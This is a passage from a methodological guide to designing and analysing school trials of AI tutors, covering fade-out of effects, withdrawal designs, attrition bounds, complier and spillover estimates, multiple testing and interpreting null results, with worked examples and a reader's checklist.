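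Using the formula anyway gives contradictory predictions. Suppose a tutor shifts pupils by 0.10 SD towards the alliances. If researchers call that direction positive, the formula predicts a shift of 0.11 SD towards the alliances a year later. If they call it negative, the prediction is 0.46 × (−0.10) + 0.06 = +0.01 SD, a tiny shift away from them. Without the constant of 0.06, both choices predict 0.05 SD towards the alliances. Even that is only a rough guess, because nearly all the outcomes in the analysis were cognitive or social-emotional, such as reading or behaviour.

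**Habits and attitudes.** Some researchers have expected gains in social and emotional skills to last longer than academic gains, because schools teach these skills less and children in the comparison group are less likely to catch up. Hart, Bailey and colleagues tested this in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, using 86 trials, largely the same ones, with 56,662 children and teenagers. When the initial effects were the same size, both kinds of gain faded at similar rates over 6 to 12 months. After one to two years, cognitive gains had, if anything, lasted slightly better. Researchers therefore have no good reason to assume that a change in persistence or open-mindedness would outlast a gain in mathematics.

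### Why effects shrink

An effect can shrink because children forget what they learned, but it can also shrink while every child improves, if the comparison group learns faster. *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) describes Building Blocks, a preschool mathematics curriculum tested with 834 children in 30 American schools. At the end of preschool, children who had the curriculum were 0.63 SD ahead of the comparison group. About 40% of that lead remained by the end of first grade, and almost none by fourth grade. In the first two years after preschool, both groups learned more mathematics, but the comparison group learned faster and narrowed the gap.

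Others attribute fade-out to later schooling. Pupils may lose a new skill if their school never asks them to use it. A very good school could produce just as much fade-out by teaching the skill to everyone else. Both explanations are plausible, but they make opposite predictions about where effects will last.

Measurement can also contribute to fade-out. If the tutor group leads by 5 points and the standard deviation (SD) of scores grows from 20 to 25 points as pupils get older, the effect falls from 0.25 to 0.20 SD although the lead is unchanged. Bailey and colleagues accept that measurement affects the size and timing of fade-out, but conclude that fade-out is real.

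When an AI tutor's effect fades, the reason can matter more than the amount. Suppose that at the end of year two, pupils with the tutor check 7 of 20 claims and the comparison pupils check 8. Researchers then remove the tutor, and a year later the difference is zero. If both groups now check 8 claims, the former tutor users have recovered. If both check 7, the comparison pupils may have started checking less because they use chatbots at home. Researchers should therefore publish each group's scores as well as the difference.

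### A tutor that stays

All of these fade-out figures concern programmes that had stopped. An AI tutor may stay with a pupil from 12 to 16, so a pupil who loses most of its influence by November can meet the same influence again that month. The long-run effect then depends on how much each month adds and how much of the earlier effect survives:

effect this month = share kept × effect last month + new shift

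Suppose each month with the tutor shifts a habit by 0.02 SD, too little for the invented trial to detect. If pupils keep 90% of the accumulated effect from one month to the next, the total effect is 0.020 SD after one month, 0.038 after two and 0.054 after three. It levels off at 0.20 SD, where the 10% lost each month equals the 0.02 SD gained. If pupils keep only 40%, it levels off at 0.033 SD. In general, the effect levels off at the monthly gain divided by the share lost each month.

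So the same tutor could have a substantial effect or a negligible one, depending on how fast the effect fades, which nobody has measured in pupils. The experiments on AI persuasion suggest an effect in between, since about 40% of the effect on adults remained after a month, and that remainder then seemed to shrink by about 11% a month. If each monthly shift of 0.02 SD faded like that, the total would settle at about 0.09 SD (0.02 + 0.008 ÷ 0.11). The invented trial would probably miss it, because the smallest effect it can reliably detect is 0.11 SD.

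The model also gives the hundredth conversation the same effect on a pupil as the first. The real effect may be smaller, because a pupil who already asks for every answer can't ask for more. Eight weeks of covert argument produced no visible build-up of effects in adults, but few of them encountered it often enough to properly test whether effects accumulate.

### Withdrawing the tutor from half the schools

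Suppose the trial finds an effect of 0.18 SD at the end of year two. Either a strong influence that wears off quickly or a weak one that hardly wears off could produce that figure. The table uses the same model, with effects in SDs and no allowance for holidays.

| New shift each month | Share kept each month | End of year 2 | End of year 4, tutor kept | Two months after withdrawal | End of year 4, tutor withdrawn after year 2 |
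|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 40% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.0086 | 99% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

If all 40 tutor schools kept the tutor, researchers could hardly tell whether 40% or 90% of its effect persists, even after four years. They can estimate this better if they randomly choose 20 of those schools to lose the tutor after year two, then compare them with the 40 schools that never had it.

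The difference between schools that keep the tutor and schools that lose it measures what two more years of use add, so it is a little over 0.18 SD in every row at the end of year four. If this difference turned out much smaller than the effect of the first two years, the tutor might have worked mainly while it was new, or pupils might already have changed as much as they were going to.

This design makes the results less precise because each comparison uses fewer schools. The minimum detectable effects below rely on the same assumptions as before.

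| Comparison | Schools | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor with no tutor, without any withdrawal | 40 and 40 | 0.110 SD |
| Tutor for four years with no tutor | 20 and 40 | 0.134 SD |
| Tutor for two years with no tutor | 20 and 40 | 0.134 SD |
| Tutor for four years with tutor for two | 20 and 20 | 0.155 SD |

In the invented trial of 80 schools, only 20 would still have the tutor when pupils study the First World War in year three. On a belief scale with an SD of 20, the smallest detectable shift would therefore rise from 2.2 to 2.7 points, still well below the threshold of 5. Measuring the four-year effect as precisely as before would take 120 schools, but the loss of precision seems acceptable because the trial could then test whether pupils keep a habit after the tutor has gone.

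By the end of year four, the trial could probably detect the 0.14 SD in the bottom row, but it couldn't distinguish 0.01 from zero. To distinguish 40% from 90%, researchers need to test pupils soon after they stop using the tutor, and the summer holiday lets them do this at no extra cost. If the company switches the tutor off in July, all 40 tutor schools will have gone two months without it by September, and the effect should be about 0.03 or 0.15 SD. But pupils do little schoolwork in the holidays, so a habit of asking for answers might survive the summer and still disappear during a term of ordinary lessons.

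Schools that lose the tutor may resent losing it, and their pupils may turn to ChatGPT. Researchers should tell every school before it joins that half the schools will lose the tutor after two years, but draw lots only when the two years are up. If teachers knew from the start that they would lose the tutor, they might never bother to learn to use it.

### Effects that appear late

Eedi, a British education company, has reported results that look like slow accumulation in a trial of its mathematics platform. The platform sets multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer points to a particular misconception, and teachers see what their classes got wrong. The trial did not include the company's AI tutor. It began in 2023 with about 3,450 pupils aged 11 and 12 in 20 schools and ran for two school years. Eedi says an outside evaluator, WhatWorked Education, did the analysis.

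Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, a newsletter by one of the platform's creators, reports no clear difference after six months. The effect was 0.17 SD after 12 months, 0.46 after 18 and 0.30 after 24. If the later results are sound, the newsletter is probably right that a six-month study would have missed the benefit.

The figures don't establish that the effect kept growing, though. The 95% confidence interval at 12 months ran from about zero to 0.34 SD, so the true effect could already have been 0.30 SD. Eedi first announced the 12-month result as statistically significant but later reported a p-value of 0.053.

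Schools also dropped out of the trial, leaving only 9 schools and 1,192 pupils at the end. Eedi reports that 81% of the comparison schools and 62.5% of the Eedi schools had left since the original draw. Those percentages would fit 16 schools in each group, leaving 3 comparison schools and 6 with Eedi. One unusual mathematics department could then change the result considerably. Eedi cites an analysis that found the groups still balanced on their starting scores, with no significant difference in dropout at the main test dates, but with so few schools, even a large difference in dropout might not be significant. A better test of growth would follow only the nine remaining schools through all four dates.

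Eedi also ran a separate one-year trial, which found an effect of 0.10 SD (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.24). The company attributes this weaker result to poor use, since 66% of teachers set the platform only as homework. That may be part of the reason, but the two trials' results are compatible because the 0.17 SD from the longer trial's first year is well within the interval.

A late effect can also appear without building up in individual pupils. The US Institute of Education Sciences summarises a large trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, an older tutoring program. Test scores did not differ significantly in the first year, but in the second year high schools with the software scored about 0.2 SD higher. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (2018) explains that the second-year students were a different group, apart from a few who were repeating algebra, so the new students had used the software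 for no longer than the first group had. Teachers may have learned to use it better, or the difference between years may be due to chance, as it could be in the Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low.

Teachers' use of a product can fall over time. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Eedi* describes an earlier trial in 175 English schools, where teachers set an average of 25 quizzes in the first year and 4 in the second. The expected numbers were about 80 and 52. School closures in 2020 probably explain some of the decline, but use was already low in the first year.

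In the invented trial, researchers can separate accumulation in pupils from improvement in teaching by testing a new group of 12-year-olds in year three. If the tutor affects these pupils more in their first year than it affected the original group, the teachers or the tutor must have changed. This requires more testing but no more schools. Researchers could detect a difference of about 0.17 SD between the tutor's effects on the two groups, slightly less than the improvement in the algebra trial.

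### Predicting year four from year one

By the time a four-year trial ends, the company will probably have replaced the tutor several times. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang have proposed getting an earlier answer with a surrogate index, which combines several early outcomes to predict a late one.

Researchers first need an older group of pupils who took the same tests at 13 and 16. Suppose the best prediction in that group is:

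claims checked at 16 = 2 + 0.5 × claims checked at 13 + 0.1 × minutes of persistence at 13

At 13, pupils with the tutor check 7 claims and persist for 10 minutes, while comparison pupils check 8 and persist for 12. The formula predicts that at 16 the tutored pupils will check 6.5 claims and the comparison pupils 7.2. The estimated late effect is therefore −0.7 claims, or about −0.18 SD, and researchers have this estimate three years before they can measure the effect itself.

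Estimating the tutor's effect at 16 from outcomes measured at 13 works only if the tutor affects the result at 16 entirely through those outcomes. The relationship between those outcomes and the later result must also be the same for pupils in the trial as for the older group.

Evidence from ordinary schooling suggests that a formula based on existing differences between children can overestimate or underestimate the late effects of teaching. Children who are good at mathematics early tend to stay good at it, which encouraged researchers to expect lasting benefits from early teaching. But most gains from teaching programmes shrink, so the formula can predict too large an effect. It can also predict too small an effect. Bailey and colleagues describe research in which at least three-quarters of a teacher's effect on test scores disappeared within a year, while other researchers still found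 benefits when pupils of better teachers reached adulthood, so the early tests had not measured whatever caused those benefits.

A new technology makes both assumptions harder to defend. A decade ago, 13-year-olds had no chatbot, so if they gave up on a problem they had to wait for help or try again later. A pupil who gives up today can get the answer in seconds, and may have had much less practice at persisting by 16. The tutor also stays in the school while pupils go from 13 to 16 and may change a great deal in that time, so it can affect them in ways that no test at 13 could have captured.

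A surrogate index is still worth calculating as a forecast. Researchers could register the prediction after year one and compare it with the measured effect in year four. If the two were close, a ministry would have some reason to trust an early forecast for the next tutor. But one close match could be luck, and a large change in how the tutor works would raise the same doubts again.

### A measurement calendar

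The calendar below adds these checks to the invented trial. "Core tests" means science misconceptions, the hard problem and the search task.

| Time | What researchers do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draw | Core tests; values; trust in an AI tutor's answers; use of chatbots | Starting point for every later comparison |
| Year 1, week 6 | Short search task for a random quarter of pupils in every school | Detect novelty |
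| End of year 1 | Core tests; trust in an AI tutor's answers; register the forecast for year 4 | First lasting effects |
| Start of year 2 | Core tests | See what survives a summer without the tutor |
| End of year 2 | Core tests and values; then draw lots to withdraw the tutor from 20 schools | Last comparison of 40 schools with 40 |
| Start of year 3 | Core tests; first tests for new 12-year-olds | Two-month persistence; starting point for the new group |
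| During year 3 | Beliefs about the First World War just before the topic, and a week after it in a random half of schools | Separate weak persuasion from fast fading |
| End of year 3 | Core tests for both groups of pupils | One-year persistence; improvement in teaching or in the tutor |
| Start of year 4 | Core tests | See what survives another summer |
| End of year 4 | All outcomes, including beliefs about the war | Four-year effect; two-year persistence; check of the forecast |

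Usage logs and the monthly audit of the tutor continue throughout, and pupils report their chatbot use every year. If money is short, the six-week test is the easiest to drop, because the logs give some warning of a novelty effect. The tests at the start of each year are more valuable, because nothing else in the schedule measures how much of the effect pupils lose within two months.

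## Analysing the results: dropout, uptake, spillover and spread

Suppose all 40 tutor schools in the invented trial keep the tutor for four years. In the final search task, their pupils check 7.2 of 20 claims on average, while pupils in the comparison schools check 8.0. To estimate the tutor's effect, researchers have to account for differences between the groups at the start, pupils who left and pupils who hardly used the tutor.

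### The intention-to-treat estimate

For the intention-to-treat estimate, researchers keep pupils in their original group even if they later move to a school in the other group. They then adjust for scores on the first tests. Suppose that, by luck, pupils in the tutor schools checked an average of 8.4 claims at the start and comparison pupils checked 8.0. If pupils who start one claim higher end half a claim higher on average, the tutor pupils would have finished 0.2 claims ahead without a tutor (0.4 × 0.5). They finished 0.8 behind, so the estimated effect is −1.0 claim, or −0.25 SD.

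Researchers should adjust only for what they measured before random assignment. Pupils' trust in the tutor at the end of year one may be part of the reason they check less, so adjusting for it could remove some of the tutor's effect on checking.

The calculation also has to allow for the fact that pupils in the same school tend to be alike. Under the assumptions used to plan the trial, the standard error is 0.039 SD and the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to −0.7 claims. Treating the 8,000 pupils as independent would give a standard error of 0.017 SD. If the tutor had no effect, that mistake would produce a statistically significant result about 39% of the time instead of 5%.

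A simple check is to average the pupils in each school and compare the 40 school averages in one group with the 40 in the other. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the effect of AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses. The effect on learning was 0.32 SD with students as the unit of analysis and 0.26 SD with classes as the unit, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which unit is used.

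### Pupils who leave before the end

Over four years, some pupils move house, fall ill or refuse another test. Each group started with 4,000 pupils, so if 80% of the tutor group and 70% of the comparison group take the final test, 3,200 remain in the first and 2,800 in the second. The extra 400 in the tutor group may have stayed only because they liked the tutor. Nobody could identify them, and similar pupils in the comparison group would have left.

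Lee's bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much difference those pupils could make. Suppose pupils in the tutor group score 0.05 SD higher than the comparison group. Researchers remove the 400 highest scorers from the tutor group, which is 12.5% of it, and recalculate the effect. Starting again from the full group, they then remove the 400 lowest scorers instead. If scores follow a bell curve, either step changes the tutor group's average by about 0.235 SD, so the effect lies between −0.19 and 0.29 SD.

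| Pupils remaining: tutor, comparison | Share of tutor group removed | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 70% | 12.5% | −0.19 SD | 0.29 SD |
| 76%, 75% | 1.3% | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD |

The trial loses about a quarter of its pupils in both rows, but only the bottom row supports a conclusion about the direction of the effect. Researchers who can trace only some of the missing pupils should therefore start with the group that has lost more.

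The method assumes that the tutor affected dropout in only one direction, which here means that every pupil who would have stayed without the tutor also stayed with it. If the tutor kept 600 pupils in the study and drove away 200 others, the difference would still be 400, but removing 400 pupils would not make the groups comparable. The same problem can occur when dropout is equal, so researchers should also compare the first-test scores of the pupils who left each group. The bounds apply only to pupils who would have stayed either way, and they leave out chance error, which widens the range further.

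Trimming separately among pupils with similar first-test scores can narrow the bounds. If those scores explain 40% of the variation and the gap in dropout is the same at every score level, the range in the top row shrinks to −0.13 to 0.23 SD.

Unequal dropout is common in short trials too. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor, among pupils revising for GCSE science, an exam usually taken at 16 in England. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 33.2% of the comparison group and 27.7% of the Medly group missed the second. The effect was 0.33 SD. Equalising dropout by removing the highest or lowest scoring 7.6% of Medly pupils who took both tests gives approximate bounds of 0.18 and 0.48 SD, so the difference in dropout alone probably can't explain the gain. Allowing for chance error as well brings the lower bound close to zero.

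### What the tutor did to those it reached

To calculate a complier effect, researchers need to know how many pupils in each group saw the content. In the earlier example, 65% of pupils in the tutor schools read a one-sided account of the First World War, which shifted their belief about the alliances by 5 points out of 100. The table compares a trial in which no pupils in the comparison group read such an account with one in which 40% of them got one from a chatbot at home. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

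| | No comparison pupils exposed | 40% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in exposure | 65 percentage points | 25 percentage points |
| Intention-to-treat effect | 3.25 points (1.7 to 4.8) | 1.25 points (−0.3 to 2.8) |
| Complier effect | 3.25 ÷ 0.65 = 5 points (2.6 to 7.4) | 1.25 ÷ 0.25 = 5 points (−1.1 to 11.1) |

Dividing by the difference in exposure recovers the 5 points in both cases but multiplies the uncertainty. It also requires a good measure of exposure in the comparison schools, where researchers have no logs and rely on pupils' reports. If only 20% of comparison pupils reported reading such an account when 40% had, the estimate would fall to 2.8 points (1.25 ÷ 0.45).

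The calculation makes two assumptions:

- Being in a tutor school changes pupils' views of the war only by exposing them to the one-sided account. This fails if history teachers who get the tutor also teach the topic differently.
- Being in a tutor school never makes a pupil less likely to read such an account. This fails if a pupil who would have got one from ChatGPT asks the tutor instead and gets a balanced answer.

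Comparing heavy users with light users avoids both assumptions, but it can get the direction of an effect wrong. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) randomly offered GPT-4 to 3,581 of 5,831 students in a free online programming course. The offer reduced exam-taking by 4.3 percentage points: 44.1% of the students offered GPT-4 took an optional exam, compared with 48.4% of the others. Only 14.2% of those offered GPT-4 used it before the exam. Of these users, 62.4% took the exam, compared with 41.1% of the non-users. Comparing these two groups would suggest that GPT-4 encouraged students to take the exam, but the students who chose to use it were probably keener from the start.

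The same problem affects companies' claims about students who use a product as recommended. Barshay reports that, as a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use educational software that way. These students are unlikely to resemble the rest.

The programming course also shows how the assumption about exposure can fail. If the offer affected only the 14.2% who used GPT-4, it must have reduced their exam-taking by about 30 percentage points (4.3 ÷ 0.142). That would mean about 93% of them would have taken the exam without the offer, in a course where fewer than half of students took it. More likely, the offer also discouraged some people who never used GPT-4 from taking the exam. Nie and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 raised exam scores by 6.8 percentage points, but that figure is hard to interpret because the offer changed who took the exam.

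### A university tutor that few students used

Spillover is an effect on people who didn't use the tutor, such as classmates, teachers or families. For example, the Bihar course's lessons seem to have reached parents. A trial at the University of Maryland may have found a large spillover, or its result may reflect differences between instructors.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose who would add an AI assistant to the course website. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on the instructor's materials. Among sections of the same course, those with the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower. Students' participation in online activities, such as quizzes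 and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower. A later version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, adds that grades were 0.29 SD lower across all courses, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those who did had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering directly. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) argues that such low use should have produced an effect near zero. If the effects are real, he points out, they must have come mostly from something other than students using the tool.

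A complier calculation supports this point. If only users were affected, a fall of 0.29 SD across all students would mean a fall of 1.9 SD among users (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student to about the bottom 3%. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD, assuming uptake was similar in the sections of the same course. Neither figure is believable for students who mostly asked just a few questions before an exam.

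The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but didn't use it. This is weaker evidence of spillover than it may seem, because non-users made up about 85% of the students with access and so largely determined the average. Even if users' grades had fallen by 1 SD, non-users' grades would have had to fall by 0.16 SD to produce the overall result.

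The assistant could plausibly affect non-users. Users reported asking their instructors fewer questions, which would mean the rest of the class heard fewer answers. The critical blog post *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) suggests that the assistant made AI seem more expected or acceptable. Students might then have turned to ChatGPT instead, which the assistant's logs would not record. The post offers no direct evidence for this.

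Chance is a serious alternative explanation, because there are only 30 instructors and both outcomes depend heavily on how strictly each one grades and how many quizzes they set. If differences between instructors accounted for 10% of the variation in grades, a simple trial with 30 instructors could reliably detect only effects of 0.34 SD or more. Matching instructors by course helps, but two people teaching the same course can still grade differently. Researchers can also collect each instructor's results from earlier years, as *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* did, and compare how much they change. That trial also relied mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, while a final course grade can include work done at home.

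The Maryland trial therefore provides modest evidence that adding this assistant to a course lowered grades, but almost none about how using an AI tutor affects students. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, has said "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has held off on offering the assistant more widely.

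### How spillover distorts the complier effect

Suppose an AI tutor leads its users to check one fewer claim, and other pupils in the same schools to check half a claim fewer because teachers set less practice in checking. The complier calculation attributes the whole drop in these schools to the users.

| Share of pupils using the tutor | Average effect on all pupils | Complier estimate | True effect on users |
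|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.90 claims | −1.1 claims | −1 claim |
| 15% | −0.58 claims | −3.8 claims | −1 claim |

The error is small when uptake is high, but the estimate is almost four times too large when uptake is low. The intention-to-treat effect remains valid in both rows because it includes everything that changes when a school gets the tutor. Researchers who suspect spillover should rely on the intention-to-treat effect and use the complier effect to check whether tutor use alone could plausibly explain it.

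To measure spillover, researchers could randomly choose some schools in which a random half of the pupils get the tutor. They would then compare the pupils without the tutor in those schools with pupils in schools that have no tutor. Comparing non-users in tutor schools with all comparison pupils is less reliable because non-users are self-selected.

### Pupils who grow more alike or further apart

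In each of the two invented classes below, five pupils rate the importance of the alliances from 0 to 100 before and after a year with a tutor.

| | Ratings | Average | Average distance from the middle pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes at the start | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 12 |
| Class A after a year | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 50 | 6 |
| Class B after a year | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 24 |

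The average change is zero in both classes. But the pupils in class A have come to agree with each other much more, while those in class B have moved towards opposite extremes.

The last column also provides a simple test of whether the tutor makes pupils' opinions more or less alike. Researchers calculate how far each pupil's final rating is from the middle rating in the pupil's school, then analyse that distance like any other outcome, comparing tutor schools with comparison schools and allowing for clustering. If the average distance were 13 points in the tutor schools and 16 in the others, pupils with the tutor would have ended up more alike than those without it. Comparing the same pupils before and after isn't enough, because their opinions may converge or diverge with age even without a tutor.

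Pupils could also become more alike across schools without becoming more alike within them. Before the tutor arrived, one school's teachers might have emphasised the alliances and another's the decisions in Berlin and Vienna. If all 40 schools then use the same tutor, their averages may move closer together. This is harder to detect, because each group has only 40 school averages. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the change only if the spread between schools fell by at least about 36%.

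The spread of ratings can narrow without beliefs converging. If most ratings approach 100, the limit of the scale leaves less room for them to differ. More careful answers also contain less noise, which reduces the spread even if beliefs stay the same. Researchers should therefore look at the full distribution of ratings and check whether reliability differs between the groups. For essays, they can measure how similar the texts are, since marks may not reflect variety, as in the Bocconi trial.

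### Twenty outcomes and one false alarm

If researchers test 20 outcomes that the tutor didn't affect, each at the 5% significance level, they should expect one false positive on average. The chance of at least one is 64% if the outcomes are unrelated (1 − 0.95²⁰). Subgroup tests count too, so testing five outcomes separately for boys and girls means ten tests.

The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.0025. Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests and keeping the 5% threshold is equivalent. Nie and colleagues did this for 15 tests, and the overall fall in exam-taking remained significant. But among 180 students from the least developed countries, the offer seemed to raise exam-taking from 27.5% to 42.3%. The p-value for that increase was 0.045 before correction and 0.68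 after. The abstract still presents the increase as a finding, although the evidence for it is very weak.

Correcting for more tests makes real effects harder to find. In the invented trial, the minimum detectable effect is 0.11 SD for a single outcome, 0.14 SD for the seven outcomes planned earlier and 0.15 SD for 20. This is another reason to name a few main outcomes in advance, along with the date of the test that counts.

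For the remaining outcomes, researchers can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they report as significant. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a threshold that rises with its position. With five tests, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the third is the last one below its threshold, so the first three count as findings. The stricter Bonferroni correction would accept only 0.004. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for effects worth testing again, but a ministry deciding whether to withdraw a tutor should prefer Bonferroni.

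### What a null result rules out

"No significant effect" can mean that the tutor changed very little or that the study was too small to tell. A confidence interval shows which. Suppose the smallest change that matters is one claim, and two trials both find that pupils with the tutor check 0.1 claims more, which is not significant in either trial. An interval that stays between −1 and 1 rules out a change that matters, while one that extends beyond that range means the trial was too small to tell.

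| Trial | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 schools, 100 pupils each | 0.1 claims | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 6 schools, 100 pupils each | 0.1 claims | −1.5 to 1.7 |

The large trial rules out any average change big enough to matter. Its researchers could report that four years with the tutor either reduced checking by at most 0.2 claims or increased it by at most 0.4. The small trial can't rule out an important change in either direction, so it wouldn't justify a headline that the tutor "has no effect on checking".

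Even a narrow interval applies only to the pupils, the tutor and the amount of use in that trial, so researchers should report it with the exposure counts.

### A checklist for published studies

A reader can use these questions to judge a study of how an AI tutor affects beliefs or reasoning habits:

- Did chance decide who got the tutor? If so, how many schools, classes or teachers did the researchers assign? Thousands of students taught by a few teachers can still make a small trial.
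- What did the comparison group use, including chatbots at home?
- Which outcomes did the researchers name in advance, and how many others did they test?
- Did students take the tests without AI, and did someone other than the company write and mark them?
- Does the main result include everyone assigned to the tutor, or only those who used it enough?
- What share of each group took the final test? If the shares differ by more than a few percentage points, do the researchers report bounds?
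- How many students used the tutor, and for how long? If dividing the effect by the share of users gives an unbelievable number, something other than use probably contributed.
- Did the researchers save the conversations, and did the tutor change during the study?
- How long after students last used the tutor did the final test take place?
- Do the researchers report the spread of answers as well as the average?
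- If the study found no effect, does its confidence interval exclude the smallest change that would matter?
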